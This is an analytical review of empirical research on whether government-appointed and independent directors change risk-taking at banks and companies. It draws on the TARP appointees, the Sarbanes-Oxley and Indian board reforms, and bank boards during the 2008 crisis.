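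Mücke and colleagues use profits and capital to test whether the appointees protected the public by making the bank more cautious or helped to run it better. More caution should have raised capital and might have lowered profits, while better management should have raised profits with no particular effect on risk. The results are consistent with better management. But the capital estimate is imprecise. Its margin of error runs from a fall of about 1.1 points to a rise of about 1.7, so the appointees could have made these banks noticeably safer or somewhat less safe.

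The accounting result also points to closer oversight. Banks set money aside for the losses they expect on loans, and managers can make profits look better or smoother by setting aside too little or too much. After the appointments, the amounts were closer to what one would expect given the bank's loans. Accurate accounts help a board see risk, even when they make profits look less steady.

Chief executives were no more likely to lose their jobs, but they earned about a quarter less, even though profits improved. The fall in pay may explain why they wanted to keep the appointees out. The researchers measured total pay without separating salaries from bonuses or share options, so their result doesn't show whether executives had less incentive to take risks.

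Sixteen of the 26 appointees stayed on after their bank left the program, even though the bank could then dismiss them. Only three departed before or soon after their bank left, and the other seven were at banks that merged or went bankrupt. The banks apparently found the appointees useful, which makes it less likely that chief executives improved results just to get rid of them. This fits the evidence of better management, and it also suggests that the appointees did not often obstruct what shareholders wanted.

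Share prices also rose, but the gain was so large that it is hard to attribute to one or two directors. In a comparison of only 19 banks in the online appendix, the banks' shares gained roughly 80 to 90 percentage points more than those of similar banks over the following year. Share prices did not clearly react in the three days around the announcement of an appointment. Tor and Stovall point out that two of the best performers, Citizens Republic Bancorp and PremierWest Bancorp, agreed to sell themselves to larger companies less than a year after their appointees arrived. The appointees may have encouraged the sales, but a buyer's offer can lift a share price without any change in how the bank makes loans.

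### Why "led to" became "associated with"

Mücke and colleagues weakened their causal claims as they revised their study. In the first draft, from March 2021, they wrote that appointing government directors improves a bank's profitability "and reduces its risk". By November 2021 they had dropped the claim about risk from the abstract, but still wrote that appointments "led to" better performance. In the abstract published in 2024, they wrote only that appointments "were associated with" better performance. Pezone explains that directors were not assigned to banks at random, so the researchers cannot make a firm causal claim.

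When choosing which banks would get new directors, the Treasury gave priority to those in which it had invested more than $25 million. It also considered how much new directors could contribute, based partly on its observers' reports, and whether it could find suitable people. It may therefore have chosen banks that were more likely to recover.

Suppose that 100 banks qualify for appointees. Half will recover on their own and raise their profits by 2 points, and the other half will not improve. The Treasury has good information and picks ten banks, eight of which will recover. Profits then rise by an average of 1.6 points at the banks with appointees and 0.9 points at the other 90. The appointees would appear to have added 0.7 points even if they did nothing.

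Of the characteristics tested, only size consistently predicted an appointment. This is mildly reassuring, but the data did not include what the observers had told the Treasury.

Banks at a low point also tend to recover even without new directors. Before the appointments, the banks that received directors had more bad loans than the comparison banks (7.5% of loans against 5.3%) and were losing money while the others made small profits. Although these gaps were not statistically significant with so few banks, and the two groups had been following similar trends, the banks with more bad loans had more room to improve.

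The online appendix addresses this by also matching banks on their performance the year before. Bad loans still fell by 3.7 points more at the banks with appointees. Even after matching, though, those banks started with about 2 points more bad loans, so some of the fall could be these banks catching up with the others.

A stricter test compares these banks only with other banks that had missed six payments. The result for profits holds up well. For bad loans, the November 2021 draft found an extra fall of 2.3 points that was not clearly different from zero. The published appendix, which allows more comparison banks, reports a clear fall of 4.6 points. Both estimates show a fall, but its size depends a good deal on which banks the researchers compare.

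The evidence that banks avoided the sixth missed payment is much stronger than the evidence about what the appointees did. It comes from hundreds of banks and a sudden change at a fixed point, while the estimates for the appointees come from 12 banks that the Treasury chose. The threat of an appointment also reached far more banks than the appointees did.

### First Banks and Royal Bancshares

The Treasury announced its first appointments, at two banks, on 19 July 2011. First Banks, in Missouri, had received $295 million and owed more than $32 million in unpaid dividends and interest, according to American Banker's *Treasury Punishes Two Banks for Late Dividend Payments*. The Treasury appointed John Poelker, a former chief financial officer of another bank, and Guy Rounsaville, a former general counsel of Wells Fargo. Royal Bancshares, in Pennsylvania, owed only about $3 million. The Treasury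 appointed Gerard Thomchick, a former chief operating officer of a regional bank, to its board and added a second director that September.

The appointees did not solve First Banks' problems quickly. In April 2013 Tor and Stovall reported that the bank had repeatedly failed to raise new capital. Banking Exchange's *TARP participants with Treasury-appointed directors on their boards* shows that by about then it had missed 15 payments and owed $60 million. The debt nearly doubled while two experienced bankers sat on the board. That doesn't mean they failed, since keeping cash inside a weak bank can be prudent and their duty was to the bank's shareholders, not the Treasury.

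The 12 banks behind the performance results include Royal Bancshares but not First Banks or Anchor BanCorp Wisconsin, the other bank that Tor and Stovall name as unable to raise capital. The researchers did not drop First Banks and Anchor because of how they fared, but the favourable averages leave out two of the hardest cases.

### Regulator-appointed directors in India

India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, can appoint directors to a bank's board without investing in the bank. Section 36AB of the Banking Regulation Act lets it appoint one or more additional directors if it believes that the public interest, or the interest of the bank or its depositors, requires it. It can remove them at any time. These appointees are closer to pure non-shareholder directors than the US Treasury's were, and they are chosen by the regulator responsible for the bank's safety.

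The Reserve Bank used this power at Yes Bank, a large private lender, in May 2019, when it appointed R. Gandhi, one of its own former deputy governors. In March 2020 it removed the whole board, and the government limited withdrawals while the authorities arranged a rescue. Yes Bank had made many of its bad loans years before Gandhi joined the board, so the case shows little about whether such a director can restrain new risk-taking.

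The law reserves seats on the boards of India's state-owned banks for a government official and for someone the Reserve Bank recommends. In 2014 a committee chaired by P. J. Nayak, a former head of Axis Bank, reviewed how Indian bank boards worked. It concluded that the boards of state-owned banks had little real power and spent too little time on strategy and risk, and that the process for choosing their directors was increasingly compromised.

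The committee was criticising a system in which the government owned the banks, chose most of their directors and gave them instructions, so its report can't isolate the effect of the seat filled on the Reserve Bank's recommendation. It does suggest that a public appointee can do little on a board that doesn't make the important decisions. A regulator that helps to fill a seat may also have to criticise decisions its own nominee approved if the bank later gets into trouble.

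### Presidential appointees at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are US companies that buy home loans from lenders. Congress chartered them to support the housing market, but before 2008 private shareholders owned them. Shareholders elected 13 of each company's 18 directors, and the president appointed the other five. The government held no ordinary shares, so these five were non-shareholder directors.

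The rules did not make the five appointees likely to favour caution. The law required them to include people from home building, mortgage lending and real estate, all of which do better when Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy more loans. It also required someone with a background in consumer or low-income housing issues, who might want more lending too. The appointees served one-year terms, which gave them little time to learn a complicated business, and they needed the support of several shareholder-elected directors to win a vote.

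In 2003 Freddie Mac's regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, examined the board's role in the company's accounting scandal. It found that the board had known of weak financial controls and of managers' efforts to move profits into later years, but had missed the warning signs and failed to follow up. The criticism covered both the elected directors and the president's appointees. Having public appointees on the board therefore did not ensure close oversight, though we can't tell from this whether the board would have done better or worse without them.

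The companies' collapse is an even less useful test. President George W. Bush stopped filling the seats in 2004, and Congress abolished them in July 2008, less than two months before the government took control of both companies. The president's appointees had been gone for more than four years when the companies failed, and were absent when the companies bought many of their worst loans.

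## Laws that required more independent directors

The US Treasury appointed only 26 bank directors, but in 2002 and 2003 Congress and the stock exchanges required hundreds of US companies to put more independent directors on their boards at about the same time. Shareholders still elected these directors. Researchers who have studied the reform disagree about whether independent directors make a company more cautious.

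### What the US reform changed

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law on 30 July 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other large companies. The Act required every member of the audit committee to be independent, but the rule that most of the board must be independent came from the stock exchanges. According to Bradley and Chen (2014), in *Does Board Independence Reduce the Cost of Debt?*, the New York Stock Exchange and NASDAQ proposed their rules in August and October 2002, and the US securities regulator approved them in November 2003. Most companies had to comply during 2004, but those that elect only part of the board each year had until the end of 2005.

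Most companies already met the new standard. In Bradley and Chen's data on large and mid-sized US companies, 13% lacked an independent majority in 2002 and 25% lacked a fully independent audit committee. By 2005 those shares had fallen to 4% and 9%, and most of the remaining companies seem to have complied under the exchanges' looser definition of independence.

Between 2002 and 2005, companies that had to change their boards gained an average of 1.5 independent directors and lost about as many executives and business associates, so board size stayed about the same. Any effect on risk is therefore unlikely to come from larger boards having to compromise more.

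The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their company's accounts and report on its internal controls, and they could face criminal charges for wilful violations (Hillier et al., 2021, *How did the Sarbanes Oxley Act affect managerial incentives*). An executive who fears prosecution may avoid complicated projects no matter who sits on the board.

### Three studies that found less risk

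*Sarbanes-Oxley and Corporate Risk-Taking* (Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter, 2010) compared US companies with British and Canadian ones that had no US listing, using data from 1994 to 2006. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, US companies cut spending on research and equipment relative to the foreign companies. They also held more cash, and their share prices became less volatile. The changes were largest at big companies and those that had spent heavily on research. Internal controls are probably hardest to document at such companies, which suggests that the Act's compliance costs explain the changes better than its effect on boards does.

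The researchers also compared US companies with each other. Companies that had lacked a majority of outside directors increased their cash more than the others did, and their volatility fell further. But they did not clearly cut investment more. New directors might therefore explain part of the fall in volatility, but there is no sign that they explain the fall in investment, which boards decide more directly.

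Bargeron and colleagues acknowledge that some other change specific to the United States could have caused the difference between US and foreign companies. Litvak (2007) raises the same problem in *Did the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Affect Corporate Risk-Taking?*, explaining that the Act applied to every public company in the country, so tests based on US companies can't rule out other causes.

*How do Independent Directors Influence Corporate Risk‐Taking?* (Jiraporn and Lee, 2018) compares US companies that had to add independent directors with US companies that already had enough, rather than with foreign companies. Total volatility fell by 24.87% more at the companies that had to add directors, and firm-specific volatility fell by 12.60% more. Jiraporn and Lee conclude that independent directors stop managers from taking excessive risks.

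These effects are very large for one or two new directors, and the two figures are hard to reconcile with that explanation. Suppose a share's variance is 100, half from movements of the whole market and half specific to the company. A 24.87% fall in total volatility reduces the variance to about 56. A 12.60% fall in firm-specific volatility reduces that part from 50 to 38. The market part must then have fallen from 50 to 18, so the company's beta, its sensitivity to the market, fell by about 40%. For most individual shares, the firm-specific part is more than half, so the implied fall in beta would be even larger.

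A new director might stop a reckless takeover, but could hardly make a company's shares 40% less sensitive to the market. The boom and crash in technology shares around 2000 is a more likely cause. If many of the companies that had to change their boards had shares that rose and fell with technology shares, their betas would have dropped after the crash anyway.

Another study of the exchange rules covered 983 companies outside finance and utilities from 1996 to 2006. In 2001, 253 of them lacked a majority of independent directors. The share returns, profits and market values of these companies became steadier than those of the other 730. For example, the standard deviation of profit as a share of assets started at 4.8 percentage points in both groups, then fell to 2.8 points at the companies that changed their boards and 3.5 points at the rest.

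These companies' average spending on research and equipment did not clearly change, but their spending varied less from year to year. Their accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulation, and analysts predicted their earnings more accurately. The new directors may therefore have made the companies more predictable without making them less ambitious.

But the way the study divides the years could produce much of this result. For companies that already complied, the "after" period begins in 2002. For the others, it begins when each one complied, which was often later. The turbulent year of 2002 therefore tends to count as "after" for the first group and "before" for the second.

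Suppose boards have no effect on volatility, and every company's volatility is 40% up to 2001, 50% in 2002 and 30% from 2003 on. The table shows the averages of these yearly figures for a company that always complied and one that began complying at the start of 2003.

| | Average before | Average after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already complied | 40% | 34% | 6 points |
| Complied in 2003 | 41.4% | 30% | 11.4 points |

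The new directors appear to have made the second company much less volatile, although they had no effect. The later start also leaves fewer years to measure how much profits vary, and profits usually vary less over three years than over five.

### Bradley and Chen's opposite result

Bradley and Chen used the same reform and found that independent directors increased risk. They counted a company as having to change if it lacked either an independent majority or a fully independent audit committee in 2002, and then made its board more independent. Their volatility data cover 1996 to 2005 and include 191 such companies.

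These companies differed from the rest in ways that might affect risk. Their chief executives owned more shares, for example, and more often sat on the committee that nominates directors. Bradley and Chen therefore estimated each company's chance, p, of being one that had to change, based on characteristics such as its size and the chief executive's shareholding. They then gave each unaffected company a weight of

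p ÷ (1 − p)

so that an unaffected company with a 50% chance counts fully, while one with a 10% chance counts only a ninth as much. The comparison therefore relies mostly on companies that resembled those that had to change.

Volatility fell sharply in both groups after 2002, but it fell less at the companies that had to change their boards, leaving it about 4% higher than if it had fallen as much as at the others. Bradley and Chen calculate that each extra independent director raised volatility by 0.64%. That figure is too low because they divided the change in log volatility by the average log volatility. A small change in a logarithm is already roughly a percentage change, so their estimate implies about 2.4% per director.

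Even 2.4% is a small effect, and it appears only after the adjustments. In the unadjusted figures, volatility fell by about 20% in both groups. Other signs of risk-taking pointed in the same direction but were weak. Cash holdings fell by about 13%, a borderline significant change. Debt rose by about one percentage point, but the rise was clear in only one version of the calculation. Research spending did not clearly change.

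Bradley and Chen's main subject was what lenders thought of the new directors. They measured this by the spread, which is the extra interest a company's bonds pay over US government bonds of similar length. On average, more independent boards had no clear effect on the spread. But the average hid opposite effects on strong and weak companies:

| Companies' credit rating | Effect of one more independent director on the spread |
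|---|---|
| At or below the median (BBB+) | 19.3% higher |
| Above the median | 17.3% lower |

The theory of risk-shifting would predict this. Closer oversight helps lenders when a company is sound, because it discourages waste and dishonest accounts, but when the company is close to failure, a director who serves shareholders well puts lenders at risk.

The bond sample included only 71 companies that had to change their boards, and the estimate for highly rated companies is only borderline significant. Still, Bradley and Chen also found the difference between strong and weak companies when they used debt levels or other measures of financial health instead of credit ratings.

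### Why one reform produced opposite answers

The studies compared different groups of companies:

| Study | Companies affected | Compared with | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargeron and colleagues | All listed US companies | British and Canadian companies | Lower |
| Bargeron and colleagues | US companies without an outside majority | Other US companies | Lower |
| Jiraporn and Lee | US companies that had to add independent directors | Other US companies | 24.87% lower |
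| Study of 983 companies | US companies without an independent majority in 2001 | Other US companies | Lower |
| Bradley and Chen | US companies without an independent majority or a fully independent audit committee in 2002 | Similar US companies | About 4% higher |

Comparing US companies with foreign ones measures the effect of the whole Act, including criminal liability and internal controls. It is quite possible that the Act as a whole made companies more cautious while its board rules made them slightly bolder, which is how Bradley and Chen interpret their result.

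Comparing companies within the United States removes any effect the Act had on all of them equally. But some parts of the Act may have had a larger effect on the companies that had to change their boards. For example, a powerful chief executive who had filled the board with colleagues may also have run a company with weak internal controls. Fixing those controls could have made the company's results steadier, and researchers would attribute the change to the new directors.

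The audit committee rule also meant that the new directors did not always gain control. In one of Bradley and Chen's comparisons, 127 of the 224 companies that had to change already had an independent majority, so adding an independent director only enlarged a majority that could already win any vote. In the study of 983 companies, the balance of power on the board shifted. Bradley and Chen report that their main results also hold when they count only companies that lacked an independent majority, so this difference probably isn't the whole explanation.

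They suggest several other reasons why their result differs from that of Bargeron and colleagues, who sorted companies by their boards in 2001 instead of 2002 and adjusted for fewer differences between companies. The date is unlikely to matter much, because the share of companies without an independent majority fell only from 14.6% to 13.3% between those years. The adjustments could matter more, because the end of the technology crash reduced volatility more at some kinds of company than at others.

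A study's result can also depend on whether it measures changes in volatility in percentage points or as percentages. If one company's volatility falls from 60% to 48% and another's from 40% to 32%, both have fallen by a fifth, but the first has fallen by 12 points and the second by 8. If only the first company changed its board, a study that uses points will find that new directors reduce risk, while one that uses percentages will find no effect. Bradley and Chen use logarithms, which capture percentage changes. The study of 983 companies uses points, but its two groups began with similar volatility on most measures, so the choice probably had little effect on its results.

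Bradley and Chen best account for the effects of the crash because they compare similar companies over the same years and adjust for each company's earlier volatility. But they hold research spending, debt and cash constant when they estimate the effect on volatility. If new directors made a company safer by cutting its research budget, the estimate would leave out that effect. Their separate results show no such cut, which makes the problem less serious.

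The large falls in volatility are therefore poor evidence that independent directors make companies cautious, and the small rise that Bradley and Chen found is only slightly better evidence that these directors increase risk-taking. An average effect close to zero would also fit the theory that directors loyal to shareholders restrain reckless managers and push timid ones to take more risk.

### Companies that only relabelled their directors

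A better way to isolate the effect of the new directors is to compare companies that all broke the new rule at first but then complied in different ways. Some could reclassify directors whom they had labelled non-independent but who met the exchanges' definition, such as former employees who had left more than three years earlier. Others had to replace directors. Both groups were subject to the same liability and internal-control rules.

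*Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?*, Donald Bowen's post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, compares companies that only relabelled directors with companies that replaced them. After the rule took effect, the share of investment that went to research and acquisitions was 28.3% higher in the first group than in the second. If that share was 50% in the first group, for example, it was about 39% in the second.

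Bowen offers two explanations. The new directors may have watched managers more closely and discouraged wasteful takeovers. Or they may have known less about the company than the insiders they replaced, and so found it harder to judge research projects. In the second case, the company becomes more cautious even though the new directors don't particularly dislike risk. The same could happen with any outsider who joins a board, including a public appointee.

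The comparison assumes that chance determined which companies had directors they could relabel, and Bowen argues that it effectively did. The result concerns how companies divided their investment, so it doesn't show that total risk fell. But it is the best evidence from the US reform that new independent directors, and not just the rest of the Act, moved companies away from uncertain projects.

### Executives' pay and fear of liability

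The reform could also have changed risk through the way boards pay executives. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2013), in *Corporate Governance Reform and Executive Incentives*, measured how much a chief executive's wealth rises when the share price rises and when the shares become more volatile. The increase from volatility is large for executives with many stock options.

In a 2007 draft, *The Sarbanes Oxley Act of 2002*, Cohen and colleagues found that executives' total pay did not change after the Act, but that companies gave them fewer options and more salary and bonus. In the 2013 version, they link the weaker incentives to lower spending on research, equipment and acquisitions. Investment fell by more than the changes in pay would predict, which they attribute to executives' fear of personal liability.

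Boards set executives' pay, so more independent boards might have caused some of this change. But companies had other reasons to cut back on options. New accounting rules soon made them count options as an expense, and the fall in share prices had already reduced how much many executives stood to gain or lose. The change in pay was also market-wide, so it doesn't show that companies with new directors cut options more than others did.

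Hillier and colleagues found that, before the Act, executives with more pay in shares and options made acquisitions that increased their company's risk by more. That link weakened afterwards. Executives therefore seem to have responded less to the same incentives, which fits with fear of liability and would have happened even if boards had not changed.

### In India, risk rose only when penalties arrived

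India changed its board rules four years before it strengthened the penalties for breaking them. In 2000 India's securities regulator added Clause 49 to the agreement that listed companies sign with their stock exchange. The clause required half of the directors to be independent if the chair was an executive, and a third otherwise. It also required two-thirds of the audit committee to be independent and top executives to certify the accounts. The only penalty was removal from the stock exchange. In 2004 a new law added criminal penalties and fines of up to 250 million rupees for each violation.

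Koirala, Neupane and colleagues (2020), in *Corporate governance reform and risk-taking*, studied 3,839 companies from 2000 to 2007. The rules applied to any company whose paid-up capital (the money shareholders paid in for their shares) had ever reached 30 million rupees, so a company could not escape them by reducing its capital later. They also applied to companies above a certain net worth.

Risk-taking rose after the penalties began. In 2004 and 2005, companies above the limit had less steady profits than those below it and invested more in fixed assets and research. The researchers also compared 171 pairs of similar companies, one above the limit and one below, before and after 2004, and again found clear increases in all three measures. They found no such effect when they tested 2002 and 2006 as false start dates for the penalties.

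The board rules introduced by Clause 49 in 2000 had no detectable effect on their own. Companies faced little risk of punishment for breaking them. Of the 1,245 companies that left the stock exchanges between 2000 and 2007, none had to leave for violating Clause 49.

Criminal liability seems to have made Indian companies bolder, though it is thought to have made American executives more cautious. Koirala and colleagues attribute the difference to who controls the companies. According to figures they cite, insiders held 58% of the value of India's stock market in 2002, compared with 16% in the United States. A family with most of its wealth in one company has reason to avoid risk, and it may also prefer a steady business from which it can take private benefits. Stricter rules make those benefits harder to take, so the family gains more from making the company grow. In line with this, risk-taking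 rose most where founders and other insiders owned the largest stakes.

How much independent directors contributed to this is less clear. Their share of board seats rose by 7.7 percentage points at the companies covered by the rules and by 2.2 points at the others, a difference of 5.5 points, or about half a seat on a board of nine. At the same time, shares became easier to trade and foreign investors bought larger stakes, either of which could have encouraged investment.

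Part of the rise in profit volatility may also come from changes in reporting. Managers who face prosecution for false accounts have less freedom to smooth reported profits, so those profits can become less steady even if the business hasn't changed. That wouldn't explain the rise in investment, however, so at least some of the extra risk was probably real.

### Board reforms around the world

Many other countries have passed similar reforms at different times. *Board governance and investment sensitivity to stock price* describes reforms in 41 countries that required more independent directors on boards and audit committees and separated the jobs of chair and chief executive. Because the dates differ, researchers can compare companies in a country that has just reformed with companies in countries that haven't yet. A worldwide crash or boom affects both groups, so it is much less of a problem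 than in the US studies.

Louis Gagnon and Alexandre Jeanneret studied 33,831 companies in 48 countries over 25 years. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *How good corporate governance reduces equity volatility*, share prices became clearly less volatile after reforms, especially those that required more independent directors. The article describes the fall as almost a fifth but also gives a figure of about 10%, so its size is uncertain. Average volatility was 44.6%.

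Gagnon and Jeanneret found that changes in investment, debt or the riskiness of the companies' assets did not explain the fall. They attribute it to lower fixed costs, especially controlling shareholders taking less for themselves. In their example, a company earns either 12 or 8, and its controlling shareholder always takes 2 for perks such as a private jet. The other shareholders get 10 or 6, which is 25% above or below the average of 8. If the perks stop, they get 12 or 8, which is 20% above or below the average of 10.

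Volatility fell more at companies with little debt, plenty of cash and many intangible assets, which supports the explanation because insiders can most easily take money from such companies. The reverse happened at German companies with parity representation, where steadier wages raised fixed costs and made profits less steady. Neither change in volatility shows that the board's attitude to risk changed.

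Ahmad and Kowalewski (2021), in *Board Reforms and Innovation*, found that companies in 40 countries spent more on research after board reforms. Rules on independent boards and independent audit committees had the largest effects. The two worldwide studies suggest that a company can take on more uncertain projects while its shares become less volatile. Measuring only volatility would therefore make such a company wrongly appear more cautious.

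Countries that require independent directors often tighten their accounting and disclosure rules at about the same time. Staggered reform dates don't help to separate the effects of measures adopted together.

### Did the change in risk make companies more valuable?

Volatility fell when independent directors joined the boards of American companies, and Jiraporn and Lee infer from this that managers had been taking too much risk. But volatility would also have fallen if the new directors had blocked good projects. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing whether the companies did better or worse afterwards.

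In the United States, the evidence leans towards worse performance. Bowen found that companies that replaced directors performed significantly worse than those that only relabelled them, which suggests that the departing insiders had valuable knowledge. Cohen and colleagues link the fall in investment to lower operating performance, though their 2007 draft found no such link. For acquisitions, however, Hillier and colleagues found that executives' incentive pay had a better effect on long-term share returns and productivity after the Act than before it.

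In India, higher risk was associated with higher company value. Koirala and colleagues measured value by Tobin's Q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets. Among companies covered by the rules, those whose profits varied by one standard deviation more after 2004 were worth about 27 rupees more for every 100 rupees of assets. Risk may not have caused the higher value, because companies with good prospects tend both to invest more and to have high share prices.

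The researchers also tested how much of the reform's benefit came from risk-taking. They estimated that the reform raised Tobin's Q by 0.89 in a simple comparison, but by only 0.38 after accounting for the increases in risk and investment. The second estimate covers only companies that reported research spending, a much smaller group, so the two are not strictly comparable.

Gagnon and Jeanneret found that reforms worldwide raised share values and lowered volatility. A separate study by Fauver, Hung, Li and Taboada compared company values before and after reforms in many countries (summarised by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, HKUST, 2018). Koirala and colleagues cite it among the evidence that such reforms raise value, particularly in emerging markets. Companies there may have gained more because their controlling shareholders had been taking more from them. Most large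 US companies already had a majority of independent directors on their boards in 2002, so the US reform had less misconduct to prevent and could more easily do harm by removing people who knew the business.

Most of these tests measure value to shareholders. At the weaker companies in Bradley and Chen's study, lenders demanded more interest when independent directors joined the board, so a rise in such a company's share price could partly come at its lenders' expense.

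## Bank boards compared before and during the 2008 financial crisis

When the US housing market collapsed in 2007, hundreds of banks came under strain, and some lost far more than others. Researchers have compared the boards of banks that did badly with those of banks that did better. This evidence is weaker than that from legal reforms and size limits, because no rule decided which bank got which directors. A bank that wanted to trade mortgage securities may have recruited directors who liked the idea, and the directors would then seem to have caused its losses. The crisis was also a single event in which banks that had made the same bet on housing lost together, so 200 banks provide much less evidence than 200 independent cases would.

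Losses are also a poor measure of risk, since a careful bank can lose money through bad luck. The better studies therefore measure how risky each bank looked before the crisis as well as how much it lost.

### Shareholder-friendly boards and crisis losses

Beltratti and Stulz (2009), in *Why Did Some Banks Perform Better During the Credit Crisis?*, examined 98 banks with more than $50 billion of assets each, in 20 countries. From July 2007 to December 2008, shareholders in the average bank lost 54% of their money. The researchers scored each bank's 2006 board on 25 features that governance advisers consider good for shareholders, covering the board's independence, size, committees and openness.

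Returns were about 5 percentage points lower for each extra point on this index. The quarter of banks with the worst returns scored 13.8 on average, and the quarter with the best returns scored 10.8. That three-point difference would account for about 15 of the 71 percentage points between the two groups' returns. Banks with more capital at the end of 2006 also did better, as did those that relied more on deposits in most comparisons.

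Beltratti and Stulz think these shareholder-friendly boards did what shareholders wanted at the time. The banks that lost most in the crisis had returned 33% in 2006, compared with 8% for the banks that lost least. The gap was smaller, at 39% against 26%, in the published version of the study, which covers 164 banks in 32 countries, according to Todesco's *Good Governance Was Not a Blessing During the Credit Crisis*. These figures group banks by their later losses, not by their boards, so they only indirectly support the idea that shareholder-friendly boards had pursued profitable risks.

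Shareholder-friendly boards may instead have simply made managers admit losses sooner. In a subset of 41 banks, those with higher board scores wrote down the value of more assets, which would fit either explanation. But if the banks differed only in how soon they admitted losses, investors should have trusted the higher-scoring ones more in the panic after the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008. Instead, the shares of those banks fell further that month than those of other banks.

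Beltratti and Stulz also argue that reverse causation is not a concern, because no bank chose its 2006 board in anticipation of the crisis. That is true, but it doesn't rule out a common cause. An ambitious bank that courted international investors might have adopted the governance features those investors liked and also bought the securities that later collapsed.

### Independent directors and emergency capital

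In *Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis*, Erkens, Hung and Matos (2012) studied board independence at 296 large financial firms in 30 countries, including 100 insurers and some brokers as well as banks. They counted every director who was not a full-time employee as independent, which is a looser test than stock exchanges use. One more independent director on a board of ten was associated with stock returns about 4 percentage points lower between January 2007 and September 2008, when the average return was −29%.

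Firms with more independent directors do not seem to have taken more risk before the crisis. Their volatility from 2004 to 2006 was not clearly higher, and neither was their estimated probability of default at the end of 2006. The default estimate is imprecise, though. If one more director in ten is independent, the margin of error runs from a fall of about 14% in the probability of default to a rise of about 28%.

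Erkens and colleagues think independent directors lowered returns by making their firms raise new capital during the crisis. Suppose a bank owes 100, and its assets are equally likely to end up worth 120 or 80. On average, shareholders get 10 and lenders get 90. The bank then sells new shares for 10 and keeps the cash.

| | Before the share sale | After the share sale |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | 120 or 80 | 130 or 90 |
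| Lenders, on average | 90 | 95 |
| New shareholders, on average | – | 10 |
| Old shareholders, on average | 10 | 5 |

New investors will pay 10 only for shares worth 10, so the lenders' gain comes from the old shareholders. This is risk-shifting in reverse.

In the study, 57 firms raised capital by selling shares, and those with more independent boards raised more. When a firm filed for a share sale, its shares fell by about 2.3% more than the market over three days. The price of insuring its debt against default also fell slightly, which suggests lenders felt safer. By September 2008, about 2% of the firms that raised capital were no longer listed on the stock exchange, compared with 11% of firms that had performed similarly but raised none.

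The link between independence and poor returns shrank from 4 points to about 1 when the researchers left out the firms that had raised capital. That fits their explanation, but the margin of error around the smaller figure still includes the larger one. Beltratti and Stulz found no link between their board index and capital raising in a subset of 41 banks, though the index measures much more than independence.

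If Erkens and colleagues are right, independent directors protected lenders at shareholders' expense during the crisis. A researcher who looked only at share returns would have mistaken this caution for recklessness.

### Which boards took more risk before the crisis?

*Corporate Governance and Bank Insolvency Risk* (Anginer, Demirguc-Kunt and colleagues, 2014) provides the clearest evidence that shareholder-friendly governance went with more risk. The study followed banks in 22 countries from 2004 to 2008 and used a broader index of 44 governance features, 25 of them about the board. When a bank's governance became more shareholder-friendly, its Z-score fell, meaning it moved closer to insolvency. It also held less capital and had more bad loans. Of the index's four parts, only the one about boards had a clear link with the Z-score.

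The link was stronger at very large banks and in countries with sound public finances. Risk-shifting would explain this pattern, because shareholders gain most from a gamble when the government is likely to rescue the bank and can afford to. Carelessness alone would not explain why the link was stronger in countries with sound public finances.

However, the timing is a problem because governance changed most in the United States, just as the American housing boom was making many banks riskier. On the 44-point index, US banks rose from 23.3 in 2003 to 26.5 in 2007, partly because of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, while banks elsewhere rose only from 24.4 to 24.8. The researchers tried to rule out other causes by predicting each bank's governance score from the average of other banks in its country. This helps if a bank's risk appetite shaped its board, but it makes the estimate depend even more on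 differences between countries.

The published version, *Corporate governance of banks and financial stability* (2018), adds a comparison with non-financial companies and a test based on a change in governance rules. It also finds that shareholder-friendly governance was associated with more systemic risk, the danger a bank poses to the whole financial system. Systemic risk is closer to external harm than most measures in this literature, because the losses can fall on other banks, their customers and taxpayers.

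Studies of board independence alone find different results. *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2010) examined US banks with more than $1 billion of assets from 2003 to 2008 and found that those with a higher proportion of independent directors had less volatile share prices before the crisis. *Does the Impact of Board Independence on Large Bank Risks Change* (Vallascas, Mollah and Keasey) followed 262 large banks in 45 countries and found no link between independence and risk up to 2009.

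| Study | What the board had more of | Risk before the crisis | Returns in the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beltratti and Stulz | Shareholder-friendly features | Not lower | Lower |
| Anginer and colleagues | Shareholder-friendly features | Higher | Not the main subject |
| Erkens and colleagues | Independent directors | No clear difference | Lower |
| Minton and colleagues | Independent directors | Lower | No consistent difference |
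| Minton and colleagues | Financial experts among the independent directors | Higher | Lower at large banks |
| Vallascas and colleagues | Independent directors | No clear difference | Not the main subject |

The popular conclusion that independent boards gambled more is therefore wrong, or at least unproven. Measures of shareholders' power are associated with more risk. Erkens and colleagues also found that firms in which institutional investors, such as mutual funds and pension plans, held more shares were riskier before the crisis and lost more during it. But a director who is independent of managers may not press for what shareholders want, or may not know enough about the bank to press for anything.

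Vallascas and colleagues found that banks with more independent boards in 2006 were more likely to need a government rescue and took more public money relative to their size. Minton and colleagues found the same link between board independence and rescue money in the United States. These boards may have missed serious risks, or they may just have been quicker to accept capital, as the findings of Erkens and colleagues would suggest.

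### Financial experts at American banks

After the crisis, many reformers blamed directors who didn't understand what their banks were buying. Minton and colleagues found that only 22% of independent directors at US banks had financial expertise in 2003, and 27% in 2008. About a quarter of the banks had no independent directors with such expertise. When the crisis began, two of JP Morgan's 12 independent directors were financial experts.

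Before the crisis, banks with more financial experts on their boards had more volatile shares, especially among larger banks. Large banks with more experts also had less capital. They did not make more property loans, so the extra risk seems to have come at least partly from how they funded themselves. Their shares performed somewhat better in 2006 and clearly worse in the crisis. The 2014 version, *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, reaches the same conclusion.

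Minton and colleagues offer two explanations. Experts may understand better than other directors that shareholders can gain from a risk whose cost falls partly on the government. Or they may be more comfortable with complicated products. If the first is right, better training would make the problem worse unless the directors' duties also changed. If the second is right, a rule limiting the bank's exposure to such products might be enough.

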